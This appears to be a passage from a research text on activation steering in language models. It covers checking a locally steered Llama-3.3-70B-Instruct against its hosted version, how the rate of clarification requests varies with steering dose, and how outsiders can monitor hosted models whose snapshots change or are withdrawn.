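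In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used this check on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. He collected responses from a hosted service and then steered a local copy, because the service did not give access to activations. The hosted model asked for clarification instead of answering on 42 of 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values. Jalal-Kamali used 50 of the 100 requests to extract a steering vector and the other 50 to test it. At a dose of zero, the local model asked for clarification on 20 of the 50 test requests, and 48 of its 50 responses received the same label as the hosted model's responses to the same requests.

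The agreement on individual requests is more informative than the similar averages, because equal numbers of changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the averages. The agreement of 48 out of 50 (96%) is also about as high as the labelling allows, since the same judge models repeated their original label 96.3% of the time when they labelled a sample of responses a second time. The check therefore gives no sign of drift. With only 50 requests, though, the true share of changed labels could be as high as 14%, so a study looking for an effect of a few percentage points would need a larger check.

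Steering then changed the behaviour far more than the change of software had.

| Added vector's length and sign | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The residual stream's median length at that layer was 12.1, about the same as the largest doses. Jalal-Kamali reports that the text stayed fluent at those doses, but doses of the same relative size stopped several of Zolfaghari's smaller models from writing fluently. Matching the relative dose is therefore only a starting point, and each revision needs its own measurements of effect and text quality across a range of doses.

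Outsiders usually can't run any of the three reuse or extraction tests on a hosted model, because they can't read or change its activations. They can regularly measure its unsteered behaviour on a fixed set of prompts. A sudden change suggests that the provider has replaced the model or its software, although outsiders can't tell which. Stable behaviour is weak evidence that nothing has changed, since the model organisms behaved alike but differed internally. Once the provider withdraws a snapshot, outsiders can't measure even its unsteered behaviour. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping old snapshots available to independent researchers, or by publishing unsteered and steered responses from the old and new snapshots before retiring the old one.
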